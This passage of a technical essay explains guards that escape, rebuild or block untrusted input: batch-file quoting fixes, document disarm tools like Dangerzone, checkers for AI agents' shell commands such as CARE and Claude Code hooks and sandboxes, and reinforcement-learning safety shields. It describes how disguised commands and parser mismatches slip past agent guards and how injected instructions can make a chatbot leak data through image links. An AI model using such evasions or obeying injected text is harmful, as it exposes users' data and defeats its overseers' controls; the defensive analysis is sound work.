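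### How other languages responded

RyotaK's report lists the responses of nine projects. (Node.js is not a language itself, but runs JavaScript outside the browser.)

| Project | Response | Treatment of batch files |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | Changed the library | Quotes arguments and refuses those it can't quote |
| Haskell | Changed the library | Quotes more characters than before |
| PHP | Changed the library | Corrects escaping that was insufficient |
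| Node.js | Changed the library | Refuses to start batch files directly |
| Erlang, Go, Python, Ruby | Changed the documentation | Leaves safe use to the programmer |
| Java | Declined to fix it | Leaves safe use to the programmer |

Node.js made the strictest change by no longer letting programs start .bat and .cmd files directly (RafaelGSS, 2024, *2024-04-10, Version 21.7.3 (Current), @RafaelGSS*). According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-27980*, the complicated rules of cmd.exe had left no safe way to escape the arguments. Developers can still ask for a shell explicitly, knowing that it will interpret the text. But Node.js also refuses a direct call with a harmless argument such as "Monday", which Rust would pass to the batch file.

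Haskell's developers added quoting, but their advisory, Haskell's *process* (2024), warns of a higher risk that the fix is incomplete or causes other problems, because the parsing rules of cmd.exe are complex and poorly documented. It advises programmers to avoid passing untrusted arguments to batch files, or else to reject those that contain special characters.

Python's documentation had promised that its library would never implicitly call a system shell. According to zooba in *subprocess security considerations needs a Windows-specific exception*, this was technically true because Windows itself starts the shell. Python's security team concluded that it could not safely detect and handle this case without causing new issues. A fix would also have made it harder for people to run batch files intentionally, so the team decided to document the exception.

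The documentation for Go's *os/exec* lists cmd.exe and all batch files as exceptions to its quoting, and says programmers can write the whole command line themselves. In October 2024, qmuntal (2024) wrote on Go's issue tracker that this was still the only reliable workaround, and that the mismatch caused ordinary bugs and possible security flaws. A warning keeps existing programs working but leaves each programmer with a problem that the Rust team, with help from outside specialists, could solve only in part.

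### When a batch file goes unrecognized

All the projects that changed their libraries had to decide when to apply the new rules. Rust's first fix applied them when the file's name ended in .bat or .cmd. But Windows ignores spaces and periods at the end of a file name. If a name had spaces or periods after .bat, the library quoted the arguments as it would for an ordinary program, while Windows removed the extra characters and started cmd.exe.

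*Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (Albini, 2024) disclosed this in September 2024. As with GitLab's proxy, the guard had a rule for the dangerous case but failed to recognize the case, so Rust did not apply its new quoting rules. Rust 1.81.0 applies them to such names too. Until they updated, users who already had the first fix could protect themselves by removing the extra characters from the name, so that Rust and Windows would interpret it the same way.

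The Rust team rated the severity as low because few programs call a batch file by such a name. PHP had made a similar mistake. Its first fix failed when the command's name ended in spaces, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-5585* (2024), which rates the flaw high, at 8.8 out of 10. The two ratings measure different things, and Albini warns that the standard scoring method may give a higher figure because it leaves out the unusual conditions an attack requires.

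Haskell also needed a second fix for names ending in spaces or periods. Node.js had a similar problem with blocking. Tenable's *CVE-2024-27980* describes a fix that did not properly handle every possible ending of a batch file's name. A guard has to recognize batch files before it can either refuse them or quote their arguments.

Blocking does remove the other source of error, which is incorrect escaping. Haskell's second fix also dealt with percent signs that the first had failed to escape. Node.js could not have made that mistake with a batch file it recognized, because it would not have sent anything to cmd.exe.

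### Sending data apart from commands

Quoting mistakes still occur. On 29 November 2026, RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust packages, listed improper quoting of command arguments in the sqz package. The surest way to avoid such mistakes is to use an interface that passes data separately from commands.

Programs usually query databases in a language called SQL. To find an employee's telephone number, a program might send `SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Smith'`. If it puts O'Brien in place of Smith, the apostrophe ends the name after the first letter, and the database tries to parse the rest as SQL. The program can escape the apostrophe by doubling it, but this works only if the database follows the same rules for quotation marks and character encoding.

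With a parameterized query, the program sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database parses the command first, then compares the name with its records as plain data, so the apostrophe in O'Brien has no special meaning. The program doesn't have to escape the name, refuse it, or keep a list of dangerous characters.

A placeholder in a parameterized query can stand for a value but not for a table or column name, so a program that lets users choose which column to sort by should check their choice against a fixed list. Some database libraries imitate parameterized queries by quoting the values and inserting them into the SQL text, so safety again depends on correct quoting. Even with true parameterized queries, a command can still violate a policy, such as by deleting record 12 when that record is protected. The guard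 has to check the record number, but it can rely on the database to use the same number.

Unix similarly keeps program arguments separate. Each argument arrives as its own string, so a space or quotation mark inside it can't create another argument, though many programs still treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Windows has no equivalent for batch files, because every argument has to pass through cmd.exe as part of a line of text. A developer who controls both the calling program and the batch file can avoid cmd.exe by replacing the batch file with an ordinary program that follows the usual convention for parsing arguments.

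## Rebuilding untrusted documents in a simpler format

Unlike a developer replacing a batch file, someone who receives documents from strangers can rarely choose the data format, because the sender has already picked Word, Excel or PDF. But a guard can rebuild the document in a simpler format. The executor here is the program the recipient uses to open the document.

### Why scanning leaves the reader exposed

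The usual guard for documents is a scanner, which parses a file, looks for anything malicious and forwards the original if it finds nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), for example, says that data imported by hand should be scanned for malicious and active content, such as macros (small programs inside a document), and that anything that fails should be quarantined until someone reviews it. But if the scanner misreads a malicious file, the file passes, and the recipient's program opens the original with the attack still in it.

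*Polyglots*, an extreme case, are files that are valid in two or more formats at once, so a scanner may check one as a photograph while another program opens it as something else. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a tool that makes a new file from an image and leaves out extra content before or after the picture or in its comments, whether or not anyone noticed it. ImSan supports 21 image formats.

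A scanner can also read a file correctly but still miss an attack on a flaw that nobody has reported. The scanner itself may have flaws. Everfox, which sells systems for moving data between networks, warns that an attacker might exploit a mistake in how a checker handles invalid PDF data, take control of the checker and reach other parts of the network. A guard that rebuilds documents has the same weakness, because it must also parse the original.

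### Transforming first and verifying afterwards

In 2018 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a pattern for safely importing data into a protected network. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a company that sells conversion software, summarizes the pattern as transforming complex files into simple ones, verifying the simple ones, and preventing active code from running on the destination system. The NCSC's related principles, listed in Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), add hardware that lets imported data flow in only one direction.

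Suppose a contractor sends a water company a maintenance report as a Word file containing a heading, some paragraphs, a photograph and a macro. A system of this kind could handle it as follows:

1. **Transform.** Software outside the protected network parses the Word file and writes a list of simple records: the heading, the paragraphs, and the photograph as a width, a height and a colour for each pixel. The list has no type of record for a macro, so the macro stays behind. This software has to parse whatever the sender put in the file, so the design assumes that a malicious file may take it over.
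2. **Verify.** A separate device checks that every record is of a known type, that the text contains only permitted characters and that the picture has the right number of pixels. The design assumes that an attacker may have written the whole list.
3. **Control the direction of flow.** A data diode, a device that physically allows data to move only one way, carries the list into the protected network. Even if an attacker controls the software in step 1, nothing can travel back through the diode, so the attacker can't use it to steal files.
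4. **Build.** Software inside the network creates a new document from the list. It receives only data that has passed the check, so it never has to parse the contractor's Word file.

In Everfox's product, one piece of hardware does both the second and third steps. It checks the data with logic circuits instead of software, so a malformed list has no software flaw to exploit there.

Verification comes after transformation because a simple device can thoroughly check a short list of record types, but not a Word file. Checking only beforehand would also leave the output unchecked. If the Word file takes over the transforming software, it can make that software write anything, including a malformed list meant to attack the next program.

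A diode alone doesn't provide this protection because it ensures only the direction of flow, according to NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. If software on the trusted side has to parse the untrusted content to make it safe, the NCSC doesn't count the arrangement as "cross domain", its term for controlled exchange between areas of different trust. At a minimum, the NCSC expects hardware to verify the content's structure before that software parses it.

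Glasswall says that government departments have met the requirement for a simple format in appearance only, by wrapping complex files in a simple format, sending them through a gateway and unwrapping them on the other side. Even if the wrapper is well formed, the complex file inside it still needs checking. The NCSC advises designers to consider such nested content and says that a robust check decodes and validates it. Everfox's product takes embedded files apart in the same way and removes any that it can't convert. If it can't parse the main file as a type it has been set up to accept, it blocks the file.

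The simple format must also have only one possible reading. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus recommends defining data formats down to the individual bits so that programs can't interpret them differently.

Even then, verification can't show that the list matches the original. An attacker who controls the transforming software can write "open valve 7" where the contractor wrote "close valve 7", and the list will still be well formed. Isode, a software company, notes that one commercial import diode checks only syntax, so another component has to check the meaning. That component could reject an impossible valve number, but it couldn't detect the wrong instruction without a trustworthy reading of the original. The pattern therefore protects the recipient's computer better than the accuracy of the report.

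The NCSC is retiring the 2018 pattern and will replace it with new ones over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between areas with different levels of trust. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) recommends this approach to any organization that expects targeted attacks, including attacks on unknown flaws, and would be greatly harmed if one succeeded.

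### How Dangerzone turns pages into pixels

Few newsrooms have a data diode, but journalists often need to open files from people they don't know. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit, maintains a free program for this called Dangerzone. It accepts more than 20 file types and always produces a PDF. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone* describes two stages:

1. Dangerzone opens the document in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access, and turns each page into pixels.
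2. It then builds a new PDF on the user's computer from those pixels.

The first stage is the most critical for security, according to gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024), because software has to open the untrusted document there. If the document compromises that software, the lack of network access should keep the software from contacting the attacker.

Raw pixels are a very simple format. A page 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high, with three bytes for the colour of each pixel, takes exactly 6,524,880 bytes. Any sequence of that length is a valid picture, so a program that knows the width and height can misread almost nothing. An attacker who controls the sandbox can make the picture show something false, but can't put a macro in it. The recipient's PDF reader still has to parse a PDF, but Dangerzone wrote that PDF.

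Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists* calls the rebuilt document a "virtual photocopy". The copy omits hidden trackers and metadata, such as an author's name, and this can also protect a source's identity. Dangerzone can't determine whether the original was safe, but the conversion doesn't depend on it. It also can't verify that a document is genuine, so it doesn't protect against forgeries.

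Unlike the NCSC's pattern, Dangerzone relies on software to separate the dangerous stage from the rest. A document that took over the rendering software and escaped from the sandbox could reach the journalist's own files. The design is modeled on a feature of Qubes, an operating system that isolates tasks in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. On most systems, Dangerzone uses containers instead of virtual machines, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Containers isolate programs but normally let them share the operating system's core, called the kernel.

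Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Reproducing the reproducible images* reports that an independent review in 2024 found no critical vulnerabilities. Version 0.7.0 later added another layer that an attacker has to get through, Google's gVisor, which keeps sandboxed software from interacting directly with the Linux kernel. The review is good evidence for the design, but it can't rule out flaws in later versions or in the many programs and libraries needed to open 20 file types.

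### What tests of commercial tools have found

Companies sell similar tools as *content disarm and reconstruction* (CDR). Some convert documents to a simpler format, while others keep the original file type. Glasswall's software, for instance, checks a file's structure against the specification for its type, repairs invalid parts, removes active content according to the customer's policy and delivers a working file of the same type.

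Keeping the file type makes the result more useful, but the recipient's program still has to parse a complex format. As with HTML sanitizers, the rebuilt file is safe only if that program interprets it the same way the guard does. A tool that copies an embedded picture without converting it also passes on bytes the sender chose, much as Zoom's server copied malformed characters into its new messages.

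Independent public tests are scarce, and the best-known results concern a single product, OPSWAT's Deep CDR. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* describes a test in which the lab hid threats in office documents, web pages and archives, then checked whether the product removed them. OPSWAT (2024) announced that the product scored 100% for protection and accuracy. SecureIQLab's *OPSWAT CDR Report Q3 2024* (2024) also reports a 100% score, for how well the product disarmed and reconstructed office files. In September 2026, OPSWAT (2026) announced the same score from the Austrian lab AV-Comparatives, which used more than 300 test cases and about 50 file types and also tested how faithfully the product reproduced the files.

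These scores are encouraging, but they can't show that the product stops every attack. Even if the 300 cases were a random sample of real attacks, a tool that missed 1 in 100 attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 300. Real attackers don't choose at random, and they can keep trying until something gets through. In the SecureIQLab results that OPSWAT published, polyglots and archives built to expand to an enormous size are marked "NA" for one group of attacks, so the perfect score for that group doesn't cover them. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* leaves testing commercial CDR tools against polyglots to future work.

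Academic work is also limited. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* notes that the literature stresses the importance of CDR but doesn't discuss in detail how it works, how effective it is or what its drawbacks are. The paper presents DeepCDR (not OPSWAT's product), a system for RTF, an older text format, and measures how many threats it stops and how the rebuilt files look. DeepCDR disarmed the malicious parts of files from a well-known dataset and left the files usable. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) tested another system on the older Word, Excel and PowerPoint formats. That system removed "most of the threats" while keeping the files functional and similar to the originals, a more modest result than the commercial scores.

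### What a rebuilt document loses

A simpler format is safer partly because it can't express everything the original could, and some of what it leaves out may be useful.

| Feature | PDF made from pixels | File rebuilt in its original format |
|---|---|---|
| Macros | Lost | Lost if the policy removes active content |
| Spreadsheet formulas | Lost, leaving only the displayed results | Can survive |
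| Digital signature on the file | Lost | Usually no longer valid |
| Searchable text | Lost unless software recognizes the letters again | Can survive |
| Headings and picture descriptions for screen readers | Lost | Can survive |

Blocking the file type would lose all of these and the document's visible contents. Votiro, another CDR company, says that blocking suspicious or unscannable files interrupts users and makes security staff spend time releasing files or checking them by hand. Votiro has a product to sell, but the problem is real for a newsroom, where an anonymous source may never send the file again. A journalist who only needs to read a leaked memo loses little by getting a picture of it instead of the original file.

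A picture is a poor substitute for a spreadsheet that depends on macros. OPSWAT suggests exempting spreadsheets from rebuilding when they are sent to or from users who need macros, such as an accounting department. This keeps the macros working but exposes those users to untrusted ones. It would be safer to block spreadsheets with macros when they come from unknown senders and ask for a plain table instead, which would also let the sender know that the file had not arrived in usable form.

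Even a harmless rebuild can invalidate a digital signature, because the signature normally covers the exact bytes the signer approved. A guard can check the signature before rebuilding the document and record the result, but the recipient then has to trust the guard's record. Everfox's guards can check and remove signatures on outgoing e-mails this way. If the recipient may later have to prove to a court who signed a contract, the organization also needs to keep the original, preferably where nobody will open it by accident.

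The losses also depend on the reader. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, can't read a PDF made only of pixels, so for these users the rebuilt document may be no better than a blocked one. Dangerzone can add searchable text through text recognition, but this makes mistakes and doesn't restore the author's descriptions of pictures. Under the NCSC's principles, users should know when a transformation has affected the content. A blind user who gets that warning can ask the sender for plain text, which is simple enough to verify and works with a screen reader.

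## Commands, tool calls and replies of AI agents

Dangerzone can turn a document into pixels because the recipient only needs to look at it. But a guard that rewrites an agent's command must produce text that the shell will still run as intended.

### From a model's text to an effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the model decides to run `mv "old notes.txt" archive`, which moves a file. The command then passes through several programs:

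1. The model writes a tool call in JSON, a text format for named values. The call names the shell tool and contains the command as a value.
2. The agent's software parses the JSON and extracts the command.
3. The guard parses the command to work out what it would do, and approves it.
4. The shell parses the command again. It uses the quotation marks to tell where each argument ends, fills in any variables and wildcards, and starts `mv`.
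5. The `mv` program interprets its arguments and moves the file.

The protection depends on steps 3 and 4 agreeing. Agreement is harder to ensure for shell commands than for dates, because the same command can mean different things at different times. In `mv *.txt archive`, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of the text files in the folder at that moment, so a guard can't tell from the text alone which files the command will move.

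Many tools don't need a shell. A booking tool, for example, can receive the room and the date as separate named values in JSON, although the guard and the tool may still parse the JSON differently. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that a guard let through none of 7,412 crafted inputs when it parsed each call once, kept only the approved fields and passed on the result. Attackers who knew the defence could bypass checks that forwarded the original text. A shell accepts only text, so a guard can't pass it a parsed command in the same way.

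### How CARE checks a shell command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for commands that agents write for bash, a common Linux shell. The name stands for Canonicalization, Attribution and Resolution Engine, after the guard's three stages. CARE judges each command separately. It receives the command and some facts about the file system, such as the location of the project folder, but not the user's request or the conversation.

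In the first stage, CARE converts the command to a canonical form by applying a fixed series of text rules once. The rules unwrap a command nested inside another shell command, standardize quotation marks and escapes, decode some encoded text and undo simple disguises. CARE starts no other program during this stage, so it never runs the command it is checking. It also keeps the original command so that the next stage can check both versions for danger.

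In the second stage, a software library called bashlex parses the canonical form into a tree. CARE then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- The structure score is high if, for example, the command passes downloaded text straight to a program that will run it.
- The type score comes from a list of about 250 program names. Programs that only read files score 0, and those that wipe disks score 1.
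- The path score depends on which files the command touches. Reading a system settings file scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70, while any access to stored credentials scores 0.85.
- The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known dangerous commands. Public catalogues of attack techniques supplied 123 of them, and Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16.

CARE adds the scores together, giving the structure less weight than the rest. Here is its calculation for a harmless command that copies a project's files to another computer:

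| Evidence | Finding | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Nothing risky | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Type | Network transfer | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| Paths | Nothing sensitive | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Patterns | Copy to another computer | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| Total | | | | 0.345 |

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15, blocks those that score 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for those in between, like this copy. If bashlex can't parse a command and the command contains a high-risk word, CARE blocks it whatever its score.

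A program that isn't on the list gets a type score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total. CARE therefore allows an unknown program unless something else about the command looks risky. With Rust's list of harmless characters, by contrast, a missing entry makes the library more cautious.

The third stage deals only with warnings. CARE blocks the command if the command matches a catalogued pattern with high confidence, has a high score in a high-risk type, writes to a protected path or touches stored credentials. Otherwise, CARE sends the command and the evidence to a language model, which must label the command "safe" or "dangerous" and use "dangerous" if unsure. The model labelled the copy in the table "safe", so the command ran.

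### What the language model changed

Liu and colleagues tested CARE and ten other guards on 549 commands that they had not used to tune it, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe. These are some of the results:

| Guard | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 76% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |
| CARE without the third stage | 76% | 1.8% | 0.3 ms |
| The same language model judging every command | 67% | 11% | 46 ms |
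| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82% | 46% | 17 ms |
| A list of 22 text patterns | 17% | 0% | 0.01 ms |

CARE gave 117 commands a warning. It blocked 94 of them on the evidence and sent the other 23 to the language model, which allowed three harmless copies between computers and confirmed the blocks on the other 20. This difference of three commands is too small to be statistically significant.

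When CARE would otherwise block a command, and only then, it consults the language model. The model can therefore only make the guard more lenient and can't catch anything that the first two stages missed. This leniency helps with everyday tasks. Across 300 of them, CARE blocked one command with the model and seven without it.

In another test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for dangerous actions. Without a guard, 449 of them ran successfully in an isolated environment. The first two stages of CARE reduced this number to 224, but adding the third stage raised it to 315. The same language model wrote and judged the commands, which Liu and colleagues think may explain why it was too lenient.

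The rate of false alarms also depends on the commands. On three further sets of safe commands, some of which contained dangerous-looking words, CARE blocked between 8% and 13%. Even at the lower rate from the main test, if 1 command in 100 is dangerous, CARE would block about 90 harmless commands in every 10,000, more than the 76 dangerous ones it would stop. It would miss the other 24 dangerous ones. CARE also can't recognize an attack spread over several commands that each look harmless. Liu and colleagues say it reduces risk only partly and still needs a sandbox.

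### Why the shell still receives the original text

CARE analyses a rewritten copy of the agent's command, the canonical form, which Liu and colleagues call "non-executed". Their algorithm returns a verdict and a record of the evidence, but no command. The agent's software sends allowed commands to the shell, which runs them as the agent wrote them.

This makes CARE a blocking guard. An approval is safe only if the shell interprets the original text as CARE interpreted the copy, but the shell uses neither CARE's text rules nor bashlex. In a test, bashlex failed to parse 11% of 65 dangerous commands. Wrapping the same commands for a different shell changed seven of CARE's verdicts, mostly because the parsers grouped the arguments of one family of commands differently.

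Canonicalizing the copy helps CARE recognize disguised commands. CARE blocked 91% of 250 dangerous commands that Liu and colleagues had disguised in five ways. It did worst on escapes and encodings, where it blocked 84%. The language model that judged every command blocked 98% of the 250, but it also blocked 25% of the safe commands in that test, while CARE blocked 12%.

If the executor ran the canonical form, it would run what the guard had checked, but the form would have to preserve more detail to be safe to run. Liu and colleagues aim for "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery", so their form can lose details that affect how the shell interprets a command. For example, a form that left out quotation marks would still show that `rm "old notes.txt"` is a deletion, but a shell that ran it would try to delete two other files, `old` and `notes.txt`. A mistake in CARE's canonical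 copy can cause a wrong verdict, but it can't change what a permitted command does.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) takes a similar approach. It produces several decoded versions of a command, checks them along with the original and uses the worst result. It also has 37 rules that suggest safer alternatives, such as giving everyone permission to read a file but not to change it. AgentTrust returns the suggestion with its verdict but does not run it, so the agent or user must decide whether to use it.

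AgentTrust reached the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 test cases, and in about 93% of those with disguised commands. Yang had already patched AgentTrust's rules before this test and does not present the result as a test on unseen cases.

### What agent products do when parsing fails

Commercial coding agents also split commands into parts before checking them. OpenAI's Codex lets users write rules about which commands may run outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. It then checks each part separately and applies the strictest result to the whole script. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't cover the deletion in `git add notes.txt && rm notes.txt`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or another advanced feature, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to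 the shell, which a rule for `git add` doesn't match.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits commands into parts and removes some common wrappers before comparing them with the user's rules. For PowerShell, a Windows shell, it replaces common short names with the full command names. If it can't fully parse a command, it normally asks the user instead of treating the command as harmless. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

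Anthropic warns that a rule against a command matches the usual way of writing it and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` misses the same operation when an option comes before `push`. Rules that restrict a command's arguments are fragile for the same reason.

Rules that allow too much are also a problem. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. When a user switches to this mode, Claude Code drops rules that would let any script run, because the classifier would never check those scripts. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete.

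### Editing a call before it runs

Claude Code can run a hook, a small program supplied by the user or an employer, before each tool call. According to Anthropic, a hook can allow the call, deny it, refer it to the user, defer it or change its inputs. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes a hook that adds `/sandbox` to the start of every path the agent's file-writing tool receives. If the agent tries to write to `/home/ana/plan.txt`, the file goes to `/sandbox/home/ana/plan.txt` instead. The tool's result shows the new path, so the agent can see where the file went.

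This is a patch, because the hook keeps the path the agent chose and adds to it. The patch works only if the file tool reads the longer path as a location inside the `/sandbox` folder. It applies only to that tool, so a shell command can still write to the original location.

Even a simple check on a path can fail because of how the path is written. Claude Code expands short forms of a path before it calls the hook, so the hook doesn't have to handle them. But on Windows the path arrives with backslashes, so a hook that looks for a folder name between forward slashes never finds it, and the call goes ahead.

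A hook can have Claude Code run the changed call automatically, show it to the user or put it through the usual permission checks. The `/sandbox` example approves its own changes. Putting the changed call through the usual checks would be safer, because the hook may have changed the call incorrectly.

Auto mode raises the problem of who has checked the changed version. Anthropic's server reviews the call that Claude wrote, but a hook may then alter it. Claude Code usually handles this as follows:

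1. It can deny the changed call, because the server reviewed only the original.
2. Claude can send the changed call again as its own, and the server reviews that version.
3. If Claude has repeated the change exactly, the hook runs again. The hook can still deny the call or refer it to the user, but Claude Code ignores any further change.

The action that runs is then the one the server reviewed. IntentFlow uses a hash for the same purpose. But Claude Code allows exceptions, and in some sessions a hook from a settings file can change shell commands and file edits without a second review.

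Hooks can also interfere with each other. Claude Code runs all the hooks for a call at the same time, so one hook may check the call without another's changes.

By default, Claude Code usually carries out a tool call if its hook crashes or takes too long. If the hook was supposed to make the call safe, the original, dangerous version may run. Users can change a setting so that a failed hook blocks the call instead. A broken rewriting hook then stops the agent's work, but someone will notice the failure.

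A person can also do the editing. Seqera, which makes software for scientific data analysis, has a command-line assistant in beta. When a command needs approval, the user can approve it, reject it or edit it before it runs, according to Seqera's *Command approval*. A user who edits the command has to predict what the shell will do with the new text. In Claude Code, a user who rejects a command can add a comment explaining why, which Claude can use to revise its plan.

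Hooks can change a tool's result before Claude reads it, much as the guard does in Ligatti and Reddy's theory. The tool has already run by then, so changing the result can't undo what the tool did. Anthropic warns that if a hook removes details of an error, Claude may go on working from a false assumption. If the replacement for a built-in tool's result has the wrong structure, Claude Code ignores it and gives Claude the original.

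### Sandboxes that don't read the command

Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that don't depend on how a command is written. The shell still parses the command and starts a program, but the program has to go through the operating system to open a file or connect to a server, and the operating system blocks the request if the file or server is off limits. Because the operating system checks the same request it carries out, it doesn't need to parse the command, and it can't check one file but open another.

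A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox "regardless of what the command does". The sandbox therefore also covers programs that the command starts. According to a lecture at UT Austin, rules that match a command's text protect against accidents but not against a determined program.

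The sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise send out private files, or use its file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

Microsoft has added sandboxing to its code editor, VS Code. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* presents it as a way to avoid relying only on approval prompts. According to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, approving a command doesn't give it more access. If a user approves a command they misunderstand, the sandbox limits the damage.

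Both companies warn that their sandboxes don't cover everything. Claude Code's standard sandbox applies to shell commands, but not to the agent's built-in file tools, its hooks or separate tool servers. Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container to cover these too. Microsoft warns that data can still leave through connections the sandbox permits.

A sandbox also doesn't check whether a permitted action is a good idea. An agent allowed to write to a project can delete every file in it. Yang gives the example of an agent that sends a customer database to an outside server over a permitted connection. A guard that interprets the command might stop either action.

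A sandbox can also block an action too late. Suppose a script deletes an old report and then tries to save the new one in a forbidden folder. The sandbox blocks the save, but the old report is already gone. A guard that checks the whole script first could block it before the report is deleted. Sandboxes and command checks complement each other because a sandbox enforces limits on files and connections more reliably, while a guard can judge what a command is for.

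### Removing links from replies

An agent's reply can have effects too. Many chatbots write replies in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures that the chat program converts into a formatted page. If the reply contains a picture, the program may load it automatically from the address given. An attacker who plants instructions in a document could try to make the model put private information into such an address, so that loading the picture sends the information to the attacker's server.

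Some assistants therefore remove outside links from replies before displaying them. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in the link filter of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work (CVE-2025-32711). The filter missed some text that the display software treated as a link.

The remedies for HTML sanitizers also apply here. Like the browser's built-in sanitizer, the chat program can parse the reply once, remove the links from the resulting tree and display that tree. If a site displays the reply as a web page, it can also use a Content Security Policy to limit which servers the browser may load pictures from, in case the filter misses a link. But the policy protects the user only if every allowed server is trustworthy, and it doesn't stop the user from clicking a link.

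Blocking the whole reply would be safe but would often withhold a useful answer because of one bad link. Removing the link keeps the answer, though the user may lose a source they wanted to check. A chat program could show the address as plain text instead, which loads nothing and lets the user decide whether to visit it.

Claude Code lets hooks rewrite the replies shown on screen, for example to hide passwords or internal server names. In an interactive session, the hook receives the reply a few lines at a time. A filter that examines each batch separately can miss text split across two batches. Early intrusion detectors missed phrases split between packets in the same way. If the hook fails, Claude Code displays the original text. If it succeeds, the removed text still remains in the saved transcript.

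## Replacing the unsafe actions of learning controllers

In physical machines, we can study the effects of replacing an action separately from the effects of parsing, because a motor receives a number, while a shell has to parse a command before running it. If a guard changes 0.9 to 0.5, the motor will apply the value the guard intended, as long as both use the same units.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, a number that scores its behaviour. It makes mistakes as it learns, and even after good training it is not guaranteed to be safe. When such a program controls a machine, engineers can put a safety filter, or shield, between this controller and the machine. The filter is the guard and the machine is the executor. Many times a second, the controller proposes an action, and the filter either passes it on or sends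 a safe one instead.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a robot in a corridor has half a metre free on its left and right. The controller chooses a speed between −1 and 1 metres per second, where positive numbers mean right. The filter limits the robot's speed towards a wall to 1 metre per second for each metre of free space left, so the safe range is now −0.5 to 0.5. If the robot moves right at 0.5 for a tenth of a second, 45 centimetres remain on that side, and the upper limit falls to 0.45. The robot can keep approaching the wall but never reaches it. This rule is a simple control barrier function, which measures how far a machine is from danger and limits how fast that margin may shrink.

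Now the controller proposes 0.9. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to keep the robot safe:

- Action masking lets the controller choose only from safe actions. If it picks from a list of speeds, the filter hides the unsafe ones. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit inside the safe one.
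- Action replacement checks the proposal and, if it is unsafe, sends a different action. This can be a fixed fail-safe action, such as standing still, or a random choice from the safe ones.
- Action projection sends the safe action closest to the proposal.

To write projection as a formula, let a be the proposed action and s the state of the machine, and let φ(s, b) = 1 mean that the filter has verified action b as safe in that state. The machine then executes

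a′ = arg min over b of |b − a|, subject to φ(s, b) = 1.

In the corridor, a′ is 0.5, which is 0.4 away from the proposal. If an action consists of several numbers, such as the thrusts of four rotors, |b − a| is the distance between the points a and b.

| Method | Executed if the controller proposes 0.9 | Executed if it proposes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by shrinking the range | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Replacement with a fixed action | 0 | 0.3 |
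| Replacement with a random safe action | Anything from −0.5 to 0.5, such as −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Shrinking the range changes safe proposals too, although a controller trained this way can learn to propose 0.6 when it needs 0.3. Shrinking can also exclude safe actions, because Krasowski and colleagues' version requires the shrunken range to have the same centre as the original range. Once the robot has moved 5 centimetres to the right, its safe range is −0.55 to 0.45, but with this kind of masking the controller can use only −0.45 to 0.45.

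Replacement and projection are both substitutions, and an edit automaton would be equally sound with either, but they affect the task differently. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) warn that a replacement may differ so much from the original action that the controller can't finish its task. If the robot has to move right to get around a box, a speed of −0.2 moves it the wrong way, 0 keeps it still, and 0.5 gets it around the box late.

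Most machines need a more elaborate safety check than the corridor robot does. Kochdumper and colleagues' filter computes every state the machine could reach with any available action, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. It works out which actions could lead into an obstacle, then finds the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed.

### What the 2022 benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated balancing tasks. In one, the controller had to hold a pendulum upright, and in the other it had to keep a drone hovering at one point despite random disturbances. They used five common learning algorithms and trained each setup ten times.

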